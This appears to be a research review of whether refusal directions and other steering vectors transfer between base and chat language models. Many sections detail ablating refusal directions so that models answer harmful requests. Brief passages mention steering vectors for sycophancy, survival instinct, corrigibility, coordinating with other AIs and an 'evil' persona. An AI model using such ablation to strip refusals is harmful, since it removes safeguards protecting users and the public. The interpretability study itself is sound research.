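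Difference-in-means vectors can vary with the prompts used to compute them, so Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the directions from resampled prompts. The cosines between these repeated estimates were above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3 models, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8. The choice of prompts within their set of 256 pairs is therefore unlikely to explain most of the movement away from the base model.

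This makes it more credible that post-training moves the refusal direction, including when one team trains several models in the same way. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test the base models' vectors in the trained models. Cheng and colleagues' results within single models suggest that we can't tell from the angles alone how much of the steering effect would carry over.

### When the direction appears in OLMo-2

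The Llama experiments suggest that the largest change happens between the base model and SFT, since an SFT model's vector worked well in the Instruct model but a base model's vector did not. But the two Llama chat models were trained separately from the same base model, so comparing them can't show what happens to one model as its training continues. Labunets compared five successive released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B: the base model, the model after SFT, after DPO, after a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the final Instruct model.

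For each checkpoint, Labunets computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer and measured how much ablating it lowered the refusal rate on 60 AdvBench requests. Ablation had a negligible effect in the base model but reduced refusals in the SFT checkpoint and all later ones. The vectors from SFT onwards were also highly similar to the final model's at every layer, so later training largely preserved the direction that SFT had established.

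The refusal direction's effect varied more across checkpoints than its angle did. Ablation reduced refusals much less in the SFT checkpoint than in the three later ones, although the vectors pointed in similar directions and all four checkpoints refused nearly every request before ablation. The Llama SFT model was similarly resistant to ablation of its own direction. Two models are not enough to establish that SFT-only models are generally harder to ablate, but the shared result suggests that they are. Neither a high nor a low cosine is therefore enough to tell whether the effect will be equally strong.

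The result for the base model is weaker evidence than it may seem. The model refused so few of the 60 requests that ablation had almost nothing to remove, and this comparison did not include addition. In other respects the test favored the vectors, because each was tested on the same requests used to compute it.

The comparison also doesn't show that SFT as a method creates the direction. The checkpoints differ in training data and number of updates as well as type of training, so Labunets calls the comparison descriptive. It didn't test transfer between checkpoints either. A natural next test would be to steer the Instruct model with the vectors from the SFT and base checkpoints. This would be cleaner than the Llama experiment because the Instruct model descends from those checkpoints.

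### Two claims that seem to conflict

Researchers have claimed both that base models already have the refusal direction and that this direction does not transfer from base models to chat models. These claims sound incompatible, but researchers tested them with vectors from different models.

The first claim comes from an appendix by Arditi and colleagues, who used cosine similarity to compare base models' activations with chat models' refusal directions. This comparison can show that a base model's activations vary along the chat model's direction, but it can't show whether that variation affects refusal, because it involves no steering. Kissane and colleagues tested this in Qwen and Gemma by adding and ablating the chat models' vectors in the base models. Both groups found the direction in a chat model first and then looked for it in the base model.

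Du and colleagues based the second claim on vectors from base models. They state that refusal directions transfer effectively only backward, but they did not test backward transfer in their refusal experiments, so their claim that it works depends on Kissane and colleagues' results. Neither team tested backward transfer in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Pair of models | Chat model's vector in the base model | Base model's vector in the chat model |
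|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Addition and ablation work | Ablation works, addition works partly |
| Gemma 2 9B | Addition and ablation work | Addition and ablation have little effect |
| LLaMA 1 7B and Vicuna 7B | Addition works; ablation fails, as it does with the native vector | Ablation fails, addition not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Instruct | Not tested | Addition and ablation have little effect |

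Both claims can be true of the same pair of models, as they seem to be of Gemma. A base model can respond to its chat model's direction even if difference-in-means would never find that direction in the base model. Much of what separates harmful from harmless requests in a base model may be unrelated to refusal. In Qwen, however, the second claim is largely false, at least for ablation.

The explanation for Gemma's asymmetry has to involve something that differs between the two models, such as how easily each one can be made to refuse or what else its vector contains. Low cosine similarity can't explain the asymmetry by itself, because cosine similarity is symmetric, so a poor match should hinder transfer equally in both directions.

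## Explaining why a refusal direction fails to carry forward

A base model's refusal vector could fail in the chat model for at least four reasons. The vector may represent harm more than refusal. Post-training may make the model refuse through features that were previously inactive on harmful requests. The training method may have moved the direction. Refusal may also have several directions, and the two models' vectors may capture different ones. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same pair of models.

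### The vector may represent harm instead of refusal

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, whether or not the model refuses them. This hardly matters in a chat model that refuses nearly everything harmful. But Llama-3.1-8B's base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so its average for harmful requests comes mostly from ones it did not refuse.

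A simple calculation shows what this does to the vector. Suppose every harmful request shifts the activations by a vector m, and every refusal shifts them by a further vector g. If the model refuses a share p of harmful requests and no harmless ones, the difference-in-means is

r = m + pg

Adding this vector at its original length adds 0.98g if p is 0.98, but only 0.21g if p is 0.21. Ablating it is also less effective at the lower p. If m and g are perpendicular and equally long, ablation removes 99% of the refusal part g from a refused request's activation when p is 0.98, but only 24% when p is 0.21. A base model's vector could therefore fail in a chat model even if both models represented harm and refusal identically.

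However, the same calculation gives the two vectors a cosine of 0.84, because they share m. Du and colleagues found very low cosines between Llama's base and chat vectors, so a low refusal rate can't be the whole explanation, and the harm part must differ as well.

Token position could be one reason. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations in three chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template after it. They looked at cases where the model's response didn't match the harmfulness of the request, including harmful requests that the model answered. Activations for these answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled those for answered harmless requests at the end of the template.

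Zhao and colleagues then took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. They gave the models harmless requests followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the models normally answer with "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made them answer yes, while adding the refusal direction did not change the answer. Removing the template tokens that follow the request also made all three models refuse less, with Llama 3 Instruct 8B refusing 59% of AdvBench requests instead of 96%.

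Du and colleagues took the vector for Llama's base model from an earlier token than the vector for the Instruct model. If the base model's activations resemble those of the chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied, the earlier position probably carries more information about harm and less about refusal than the later one.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the mismatch more carefully in OLMo-3-7B and found a cosine of 0.155 between the base model's vector and the instruction-tuned model's refusal direction. This is above chance, since a random baseline matched to the spread of the activations stayed below 0.070 in 95% of draws. Noise does not explain the low value, because each model's estimates had a reliability of 0.99 across random halves of the prompts. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base model's vector settled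 into its final form, but its cosine with the refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

Reblitz-Richardson also built a three-dimensional subspace from contrasts between moral and neutral texts, and post-training changed it less than the refusal direction. Its cosine with the base model's version was still about 0.76 after all the later training. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training largely builds refusal afresh. The low cosine for refusal is good evidence that the base model's contrast points elsewhere, but the base model may already have had a usable refusal direction that the contrast missed. OLMo-3 is also an awkward model for studying refusal, since its instruction-tuned version refused only 25% of the test requests before ablation.

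Gemma 2 9B is harder to explain this way. Kissane and colleagues both induced and removed refusals in its base model with that model's own vector, so the vector did not represent only harm. Yet Du and colleagues' base vector had almost no effect in the chat model.

Even a pure harm vector should have had some effect when added. Zhao and colleagues found that adding a harmfulness direction also makes chat models refuse, presumably because they treat the request as harmful. Llama's base vector caused refusals in the SFT model but barely did so in the Instruct model. The harm explanation therefore fits Llama better than Gemma, but even for Llama it does not by itself explain why the Instruct model hardly responded.

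### Post-training may make existing features fire in new places

Difference-in-means can only find features that are active while the model reads the chosen requests. If a base model has a feature that could produce refusals but rarely fires on harmful requests, that feature will hardly show up in the vector. Post-training could make it fire on those requests without creating a new feature.

This idea builds on the 2024 finding that SAEs trained on a base model usually also work on its chat model. One test replaces the chat model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the prediction loss was 1.70 without an SAE, 1.78 with one trained on the chat model and 1.80 with one trained on the base model. Setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.37. These figures exclude activations with unusually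 large norms, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and which the base SAE reconstructed badly.

Gemma v1 2B was the exception. Using the base model's SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, while using the chat model's own SAE raised it only to 3.19. Post-training had changed this model's weights more than usual, so we can't assume that SAEs transfer well between every pair of base and chat models.

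To study why SAEs transfer, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers each. Every SAE had 65,536 features and used 100 of them at a time. Switching from web text to chat text increased the share of variance that the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Most of the increase came from the change in text rather than from post-training.

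The obvious reason for such good transfer would be that the two models' activations are almost the same. To check this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical web text and selected the tokens where the activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up about 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens they calculated two ratios:

explained ratio = (SAE's error on the chat activation) / (difference between the chat and base activations)

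intersection ratio = (number of features active in both models) / (number active in either)

Both error terms are mean squared errors. The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, a ratio of 0.25 means that they share only 40. So the base SAE could reconstruct the changed activations, but largely with different features.

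The intersection ratio would be more convincing with a baseline. Small changes in an SAE's input can switch features on and off, so some turnover would occur even without a meaningful change in the model. Computing the same ratio on tokens whose activations barely changed would show how much turnover to expect from this effect.

#### The refusal experiment

Galichin and colleagues then applied the idea to refusal in Gemma-2-2B. In both the base and chat models, they measured how much more strongly each feature in the base model's SAE fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They selected the top features from each model and looked for the weighted sum, with non-negative weights, that came closest to the chat model's refusal direction.

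They tested the resulting directions in the chat model. The safety score in the table is the share of responses that a classifier judged safe across 100 harmful requests. Without steering, this score was 1.0. The refusal score is based on 100 harmless requests.

| Features chosen by their activity in | Cosine, 8 features | Cosine, 64 features | Safety score after ablation, 64 features | Refusal score after addition, 64 features |
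|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.30 | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 0.5 |
| Base model | 0.12 | 0.34 | about 0.7 | below 0.05 |

Only five features were in both sets of 64. The features that distinguish harmful requests in the base model are therefore mostly different from those that do so in the chat model, even though all of them come from the same base SAE. The comparison favored the base model's features because the researchers fitted them to the chat model's refusal direction, an advantage that an ordinary base vector doesn't have.

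A cosine of 0.51 is still modest, since it means the 64 features account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. But it is well above chance. The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions would reach a cosine of about √(64/2304), or 0.17, even with negative weights allowed. Ablating the partial reconstruction also worked as well as ablating the full direction, so much of what the reconstruction leaves out may have little to do with refusal.

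If the same happens in Gemma 2 9B, it could explain why vectors carry over from the chat model to the base model but not from base to chat. The chat model's vector would act on features that the base model also has, while the base model's vector would mostly contain features that the chat model does not use to refuse.

The difference in prompt format is a serious problem for this interpretation. Galichin and colleagues recorded the chat model's activations at the last token of the chat template, but recorded the base model's at a line break after the plain instruction, so some features may have differed because the tokens did. Running both models in both formats would show how much of the drift is due to training. They also assume that base models lack refusal, which Kissane and colleagues' results contradict for several other models.

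### Post-training may also create new features

An SAE trained only on a base model is poorly suited to finding features that instruction tuning adds, because its dictionary contains only directions that were useful for the base model's activations. On the tuned model, it approximates the new features with old ones or leaves them in the reconstruction error.

A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that avoids this by learning from both models at once. Each feature has one activation strength but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's direction in the base model is close to zero in length, the feature appears to be specific to the chat model.

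Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the original crosscoder training method wrongly marks many features as chat-only. It penalises the length of each direction, which can shrink the base model's direction to zero even when the feature is present in that model. It can also represent one shared concept with separate features for the two models. In Gemma-2-2B, the method marked 3,176 features as chat-only, but most were not specific to the chat model.

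The researchers then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features in each batch and has no length penalty. Most of its chat-only features passed their checks. Several concerned refusal. One fired on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another fired on statements based on stereotypes.

These features also affected the model's output. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that ranked as most specific to the chat model in this crosscoder, added either the more specific or the less specific half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the less specific half closed only 6%.

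This seems to be evidence against feature drift, but it doesn't settle the question because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire in different places. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on template tokens, where they may not have been useful to a base model.

Backward transfer, which applies a chat model's direction to its base model, is better evidence. The base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B already respond to their chat models' directions, which suggests that the underlying features existed before instruction tuning.

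### The training method may move the direction

The refusal direction also depends on the post-training method. Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods (SFT, SFT with reasoning and ORPO) and found that they produced different refusal directions from the same base models. If the only problem were how a base model represents harmful requests, there would be little reason for the chat models to differ.

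The methods also changed where the direction was strongest. After SFT and ORPO, the difference between harmful and harmless activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, relative to the activations' overall size, peaked between layers 22 and 30. After SFT with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network with no sharp peak.

Timing may be part of the reason. After SFT with reasoning, Gemma and Qwen write their reasoning before they answer, so the decision to refuse may not form until after the prompt ends. A vector taken from the prompt would then represent an earlier stage of that decision than it would in a model that answers immediately.

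The trained models also refuse at different rates. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts that includes several kinds of jailbreak, Gemma's base model gave harmful responses 72% of the time. This fell to 31% after SFT, 8% after SFT with reasoning and 0% after ORPO. As with base models, a model that refuses more of the requests used for extraction gets a vector with a larger refusal component. Some of the differences between methods could therefore reflect refusal rates rather than a different mechanism. ORPO's separate training set is another possible cause.

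The layer at which researchers add a vector can matter as much as its angle. In Gemma after SFT with reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues added the model's own vector at the layers where it was relatively large, which lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it at the layers with the largest causal effect on refusal lowered the rate by only about 5 points. A base model's vector could also work poorly in a chat model because researchers add it at the wrong layer.

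Training differences do not always prevent transfer, though. The SFT model's vector worked well in Llama's separately trained Instruct model. The post-training method probably affects the exact direction and its strength, but in Llama and OLMo-2, base models differ more from post-trained models than post-trained models differ from each other.

### Refusal may have several directions

Chat models refuse for many reasons besides harm, including missing information and requests for things they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B's chat model, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

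Adding almost any of these directions with enough strength made the three chat models they tested refuse nearly all requests, harmful or harmless, though the wording varied. A direction from incomplete requests, for example, produced short expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar effect in Gemma's chat model on questions about the model itself. Adding the direction for harmful content raised the frequency of content-safety words from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while the model continued to refuse.

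Ablation depended much more on the choice of direction. On a pool of harmful requests that Gemma normally refused, ablating the direction for any one kind of refusal stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81.1%. Ablating the main safety direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on these requests, but Joad and colleagues also report that it made safety refusals collapse in another test. These two results are hard to reconcile, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

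If a base model's vector captures a different kind of refusal from the chat model's, it should transfer under addition but fail under ablation. Llama's SFT model fits this pattern, although ablating its own vector did not work well either. Llama's Instruct model and Gemma 2 9B do not fit, because the base vector failed under both addition and ablation. Qwen 1.5 0.5B shows the opposite pattern.

Refusals of harmful requests also seem more uniform than refusals in general. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found highly consistent directions for harmful requests across tasks, and ablating a single direction cut refusals from 68% to 20%. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction was enough to reliably induce and remove refusals that came from safety training in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B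 and Qwen2.5-3B. Different extraction methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well.

Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to refuse every request, however harmless. Even five directions together could not reliably control these refusals, and ablating the directions for safety refusals hardly reduced them.

This explanation could apply to base models that refuse partly because they fail to understand a request or because they predict that a character would decline. LLaMA 1's "incompetent refusals" are a plausible example. The explanation is less convincing for models such as Gemma 2 9B, whose refusals closely resemble those of a chat model.

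Random variation between extractions is also a poor explanation, since resampling the prompts within one model usually changes the direction very little. If the two vectors point in different directions, the cause must be a consistent difference between the models, the prompt formats or the token positions.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test all four explanations. Researchers would start with a base model that refuses a fair number of harmful requests and train two chat models from it, using the same prompts but different methods. They would then extract three things from the base model:

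- the usual vector, from harmful and harmless requests
- a vector from harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered, which keeps harm roughly constant
- a set of several refusal directions, from different kinds of refusal.

They would test each of these in both chat models by adding it at several strengths and by ablating it, with random directions as controls. They would also use the base model's SAE to find the features that fire on harmful requests in the chat models, and steer the base model with those features. All three models would need the same prompt format and token positions, and a second run in the chat template would show how much the format matters.

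| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| The vector from refused and answered requests transfers, but the usual one does not | The usual vector mainly represents harm |
| Both vectors fail, but the features found in the chat models control refusal in the base model | Existing features fire in new places |
| The base model's vectors transfer to one chat model but not to the other | The training method moves the direction |
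| Ablating one base direction fails, but ablating several together works | Refusal has several directions |

If the chat models' full refusal directions had an effect in the base model but the features from the chat models did not, the SAE would probably have missed something important. If neither had an effect, post-training might have created new features or a new way of using old ones.

The second vector would be the hardest to obtain. At Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate of 21%, collecting 128 refusals would take about 610 harmful requests, more than the 520 in AdvBench. The refused requests might also be more blatantly harmful than the answered ones, so researchers would have to match the two groups for topic and severity. Ablating several directions could also damage the model's responses. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B began to respond incoherently when they removed three or more,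 so the test would have to count coherent answers rather than just the absence of refusals.

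## Testing other steering vectors across the same gap

Refusal directions mostly fail to carry over from base models to chat models, but refusal may be a special case. Researchers have also moved vectors for truthfulness, output format, mathematical reasoning and character traits between base and post-trained models, often with better results. These results are hard to compare because some of the tests are much easier to pass than others.

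### Truthfulness

Du and colleagues tested truthfulness on the three Llama-3.1-8B models they had used for refusal. They collected short factual statements, half of them false, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." Each prompt gave two true and two false examples, then a new statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE. The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector, t, between true and false statements at the last token of the prompt.

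They first used t as a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations without changing them. The probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as σ(tᵀh), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They computed t from five of six sets of statements and tested it on the remaining set, repeating this for each set. On the Instruct model's activations, the base model's probe and the Instruct model's own probe differed by at most 3.76 percentage points. That gap was on Spanish–English translations, where the base model's probe scored higher (98.94% against 95.18%).

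A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Du and colleagues also steered with t. They added it to make the model call false statements true and subtracted it to make the model call true statements false. They measured the effect as the change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), divided by the largest change possible. If a false statement starts at −0.80 and steering raises it to 0.82, the effect is 1.62/1.80, or 0.90.

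| Statements about | Native vector in Instruct | Base model's vector in Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Symbols of chemical elements | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Mixed facts | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Dividing the second column of results by the first gives an approximate normalised gain of between 0.96 and 1.06. In the SFT model, the base model's vector did slightly better than the native one on all six sets. Experiments with Mistral 7B led to the same conclusion. The researchers added these vectors at their original length, as they did for refusal, so the difference between the two behaviours isn't due to more careful tuning.

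The test favours transfer in two ways. The vector comes from the token just before the answer, where the model is about to write TRUE or FALSE, so t may partly represent the next word instead of a belief about the statement. The four examples also give the base and Instruct models the same narrow task, which removes much of the usual difference between them. Steering free-text answers would be a harder test.

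Du and colleagues also studied factual knowledge by copying whole activations between models. They recorded an activation while one model read a true statement, then inserted it into another model reading a matching false one. If the second model's answer moved towards TRUE, the activation carried the relevant knowledge. Copying from the base model to a post-trained model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Refusal in Gemma showed the opposite asymmetry. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones that the base model can't use. A whole activation contains far more than one direction, so these results are only loosely comparable to those for steering vectors.

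### Choosing between two printed answers

Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B and used them in its chat version. They covered seven behaviours:

- refusal
- sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear
- hallucination
- corrigibility, or accepting changes by the developers
- survival instinct
- preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later
- coordinating with other AIs.

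Each question listed two answers, A and B, one of which showed the behaviour. To build a vector, the researchers ended each question with one letter and then the other, took the difference in activations at the letter, and averaged it over many questions. They tested the vectors on 50 new questions in the same format and measured the probability the model gave the letter that matched the behaviour.

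The base model's vectors had a substantial effect in the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. The similarity between the two models' vectors fell from layer to layer, except for a peak between layers 7 and 15. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback changed these layers less than others. That may be right, but the chat model's own vectors also worked best at around layer 13, so some of the peak in transfer may occur because steering with any vector works best around there. Computing the normalised gain at each layer would separate the two explanations.

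This positive result for refusal seems to conflict with the later failures in Llama-3.1-8B. The test format may explain much of the difference. In a two-answer question, the refusal is already written out, so steering only has to make one letter more likely. The model also has little room for a vague reply that counts as neither answer.

The score for a two-answer question also picks up small changes that would not show in open-ended responses. Suppose a vector lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1. If the model was evenly split between the two letters, the probability of the refusing answer falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the model was 99% likely to start its response with a refusal, that probability falls only to about 0.97, and a model that always picks the most likely next token would write the same refusal as before. Chat models are often close to such extremes on open-ended requests, as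 Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was in Du and colleagues' refusal tests.

Panickssery and colleagues' results for native vectors support this explanation. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the native refusal vector changed which letter the model preferred but hardly affected its open-ended answers at the same standard strength. GPT-4 rated refusal in these answers on a ten-point scale, and the average was 4.62 without steering, 4.62 with the vector added and 4.60 with it subtracted. For corrigibility, the average was 2.82 without steering, 4.70 with the vector added and 2.30 with it subtracted. A base model's refusal vector could therefore change the model's letter choice without affecting open-ended refusals, since even the native vector barely affected them at that strength.

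The conflict could also come from how the researchers built the vectors. In the Llama 2 experiment, both prompts in a pair contained the same request, so its harmfulness cancelled out when one activation was subtracted from the other. Du and colleagues subtracted activations on harmless requests from activations on harmful ones, which leaves the harmfulness in. The base model's vector in the Llama 2 experiment may therefore have had more to do with refusing than theirs did. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 also went through different post-training. Testing both kinds of vector on both kinds of question, in one pair of models, would show which difference matters most.

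### Following instructions about format

Vectors for following instructions have gone in the other direction, from instruction-tuned models to base models. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in lowercase or in the data format JSON. They ran a model on the same request with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. They scaled this vector to length 1, giving u, and set the steering strength separately for each activation:

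c = z̄ − uᵀh

Here z̄ is the average component along u when the prompt contains the instruction. Adding cu brings each activation to that average, so an activation already close to it changes very little.

Stolfo and colleagues found that vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B helped both base models follow format instructions, whether or not the prompt also contained the instruction. In the 2B model, these vectors worked better than the base model's own. The researchers do not report the same advantage in the 9B model. A vector for brevity also carried over to the 9B base model, which wrote shorter answers as the vector's strength increased.

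A transferred vector can beat a native one, perhaps because of how base models respond to instructions. A base model often fails to follow an instruction to write in lowercase, so adding the instruction may change its activations without preparing it to comply. Its vector would then capture little of the behaviour, like a refusal vector from a base model that rarely refuses. An instruction-tuned model usually complies, so its vector should capture more. This would also explain why only the 2B model benefited, if the smaller base model is worse at following instructions, but the experiment did not test that.

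The base models' pretraining data probably also included plenty of JSON, bulleted lists and lowercase text, so the vectors may only have had to select a style the models could already produce. This would explain why backward transfer worked. The researchers did not test forward transfer, so their results can't show whether a base model's format vectors would work in a chat model.

### Vectors trained for mathematics

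All the vectors so far came from subtracting average activations, but *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained its vectors with reinforcement learning. The researchers froze a model's weights, gave each layer a vector that started at zero, and adjusted the vectors so that the model solved more mathematics problems. They then inserted one model's vectors into a related model. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

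| Recipient | Vectors from | Unsteered | Native vectors | Transferred vectors | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | Base | 13.44 | 23.82 | 23.22 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Instruct | 0.52 | 22.72 | 9.02 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Base | 35.82 | 38.89 | 37.51 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Instruct | 12.04 | 36.44 | 20.78 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, base model's template | Base | 3.33 | 21.76 | 17.03 | 0.74 |
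| Llama-3.1-8B base | Instruct, trained in base model's template | 0.91 | 9.18 | 3.24 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, chat-token template | Base | 11.81 | 26.14 | 11.66 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | Instruct, trained in chat-token template | 0.91 | 9.18 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

When both Llama models used the same template, forward transfer beat backward transfer in all three pairs, again the reverse of the pattern for refusal in Gemma. One possible reason is that the Instruct models could already lay out a solution, so their vectors did not have to add that ability, which the base models may have needed. The gain of 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct is weak evidence, because the native vectors improved that model by only about three points.

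The results in the Llama rows depend heavily on the template. In the main comparison, the researchers ran the Instruct model in the same plain-text template as the base model, and the base model's vectors raised the Instruct model's score by 13.70 points. When they switched the Instruct model to a template with chat tokens, the base model's vectors had no effect, although native vectors still added more than 14 points. The gain fell from 0.74 to about zero, even though the recipient's weights were the same.

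Even in the successful transfer, the template explains part of the gain. Without steering, the Instruct model scored 3.33 in the base model's template and 11.81 in the one with chat tokens. The base model's vectors added 13.7 points, but about 8.5 of those only raised the Instruct model to the score it could already reach with chat tokens. The remaining five or so points are better evidence of improved reasoning.

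Another experiment in the same study suggests why trained vectors might depend on the format. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen trained further on mathematics, a vector trained for the last layer alone mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about three-quarters of that vector's benefit. A vector that works partly by changing the first word could easily fail when different tokens come before that word. But the transferred vectors covered every layer, so a change in the first word probably explains only some of their effect.

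*Small Vectors, Big Effects* concludes that post-training largely preserves the directions associated with better math performance. That conclusion is too strong for Llama, given the results with chat tokens. Sharing a model family also doesn't guarantee transfer, since vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B Instruct by about one point.

These gains are not directly comparable with those for difference-in-means vectors. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared trained vectors with several kinds of untrained vector on nine behaviours in 18 models. The trained vectors scored 0.68 on average, against 0.17 for the best untrained vector in each run. The two kinds scored almost the same on writing in bullet points (0.89 and 0.88), but the untrained vectors failed to make the models write in French or like a pirate. A trained vector's success therefore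 does not imply that a difference-in-means vector would work as well.

A difference-in-means vector carried over for one reasoning behaviour, backtracking, in which a model stops, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model made from it, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed a vector from each model's activations on text written by the reasoning model, using tokens shortly before it backtracked. The two vectors had a cosine of about 0.74. The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as its own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model therefore already had a usable direction, and further training seems to have linked it to backtracking. They tested only one reasoning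 model and measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm". Random noise also increased backtracking somewhat, though clearly less than the vector did.

### Character traits

The best evidence that a base model's vectors can change a chat model's open-ended responses comes from persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for being evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's base training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to play a role, so the team wrote contrasting descriptions of a character called Alex, such as malicious and kind, and had the model continue a story about him. A second language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only coherent ones that displayed the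 intended trait. They computed each vector by subtracting the average activations on one set of continuations from those on the contrasting set. Unlike the usual refusal vector, these vectors came from text in which the model was displaying the behaviour.

Steering vectors from the OLMo-3-7B base model were added to its SFT, DPO and final Instruct versions, using the chat models' own format and neutral questions. The vectors still increased their target traits in the final Instruct model. Some effective vectors came from as little as 0.22% of the way through base training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Later vectors generally worked better. DPO weakened the effects more than the other training stages did but did not remove them.

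Moskvoretskii and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for the Instruct models, which Du and colleagues did not do in their refusal tests. They expressed strength as a fraction of the activations' average length. For evil in OLMo-3-7B, it rose only from 0.5 in the base model to 0.55 in the Instruct model, but for impoliteness in Apertus-8B it rose from 0.15 to 0.7. A vector that seems to fail at its original strength may therefore just need to be stronger, although steering that strongly can also make responses less coherent.

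The transfer tests measured how much each trait increased, without dividing by the effect of the Instruct model's own vector, so they show that the base vectors worked but not how close their effects came to those of native vectors. The team also tested random vectors of equal length in the base checkpoints, where they had almost no effect, but did not test them in the Instruct models. Doing so would strengthen the evidence for transfer.

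Results in Apertus-8B varied more by trait, even with the same method and pair of models. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly carried over even from early checkpoints, but vectors for evil had almost no effect in the Instruct model if they came from checkpoints before about 13 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested backward transfer in two larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers took an instruction-tuned model's average activations in its usual role as an assistant and subtracted its average over many other roles. They added the resulting vector to the base model's activations while it completed openings such as "My job is to". The base models then described more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. The study concludes that the assistant character builds mainly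 on helpful human characters from pretraining and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, later. The completions fit this conclusion well, but they don't show whether a vector taken from a base model could control the assistant.

### Two proposed explanations

The table below leaves out the open-ended refusal tests and collects the other cases.

| Source | Behaviour | Models and direction | Test | Result |
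|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B to Instruct, forward | Answering TRUE or FALSE | About as good as native |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Seven behaviours, including refusal | Llama 2 7B to Chat, forward | Choosing A or B | Works, mostly at layers 10–15 |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Format instructions | Gemma 2 2B, backward | Open-ended, checked by a program | Better than native |
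| Stolfo and colleagues | Format and brevity | Gemma 2 9B, backward | Open-ended, checked by a program | Works |
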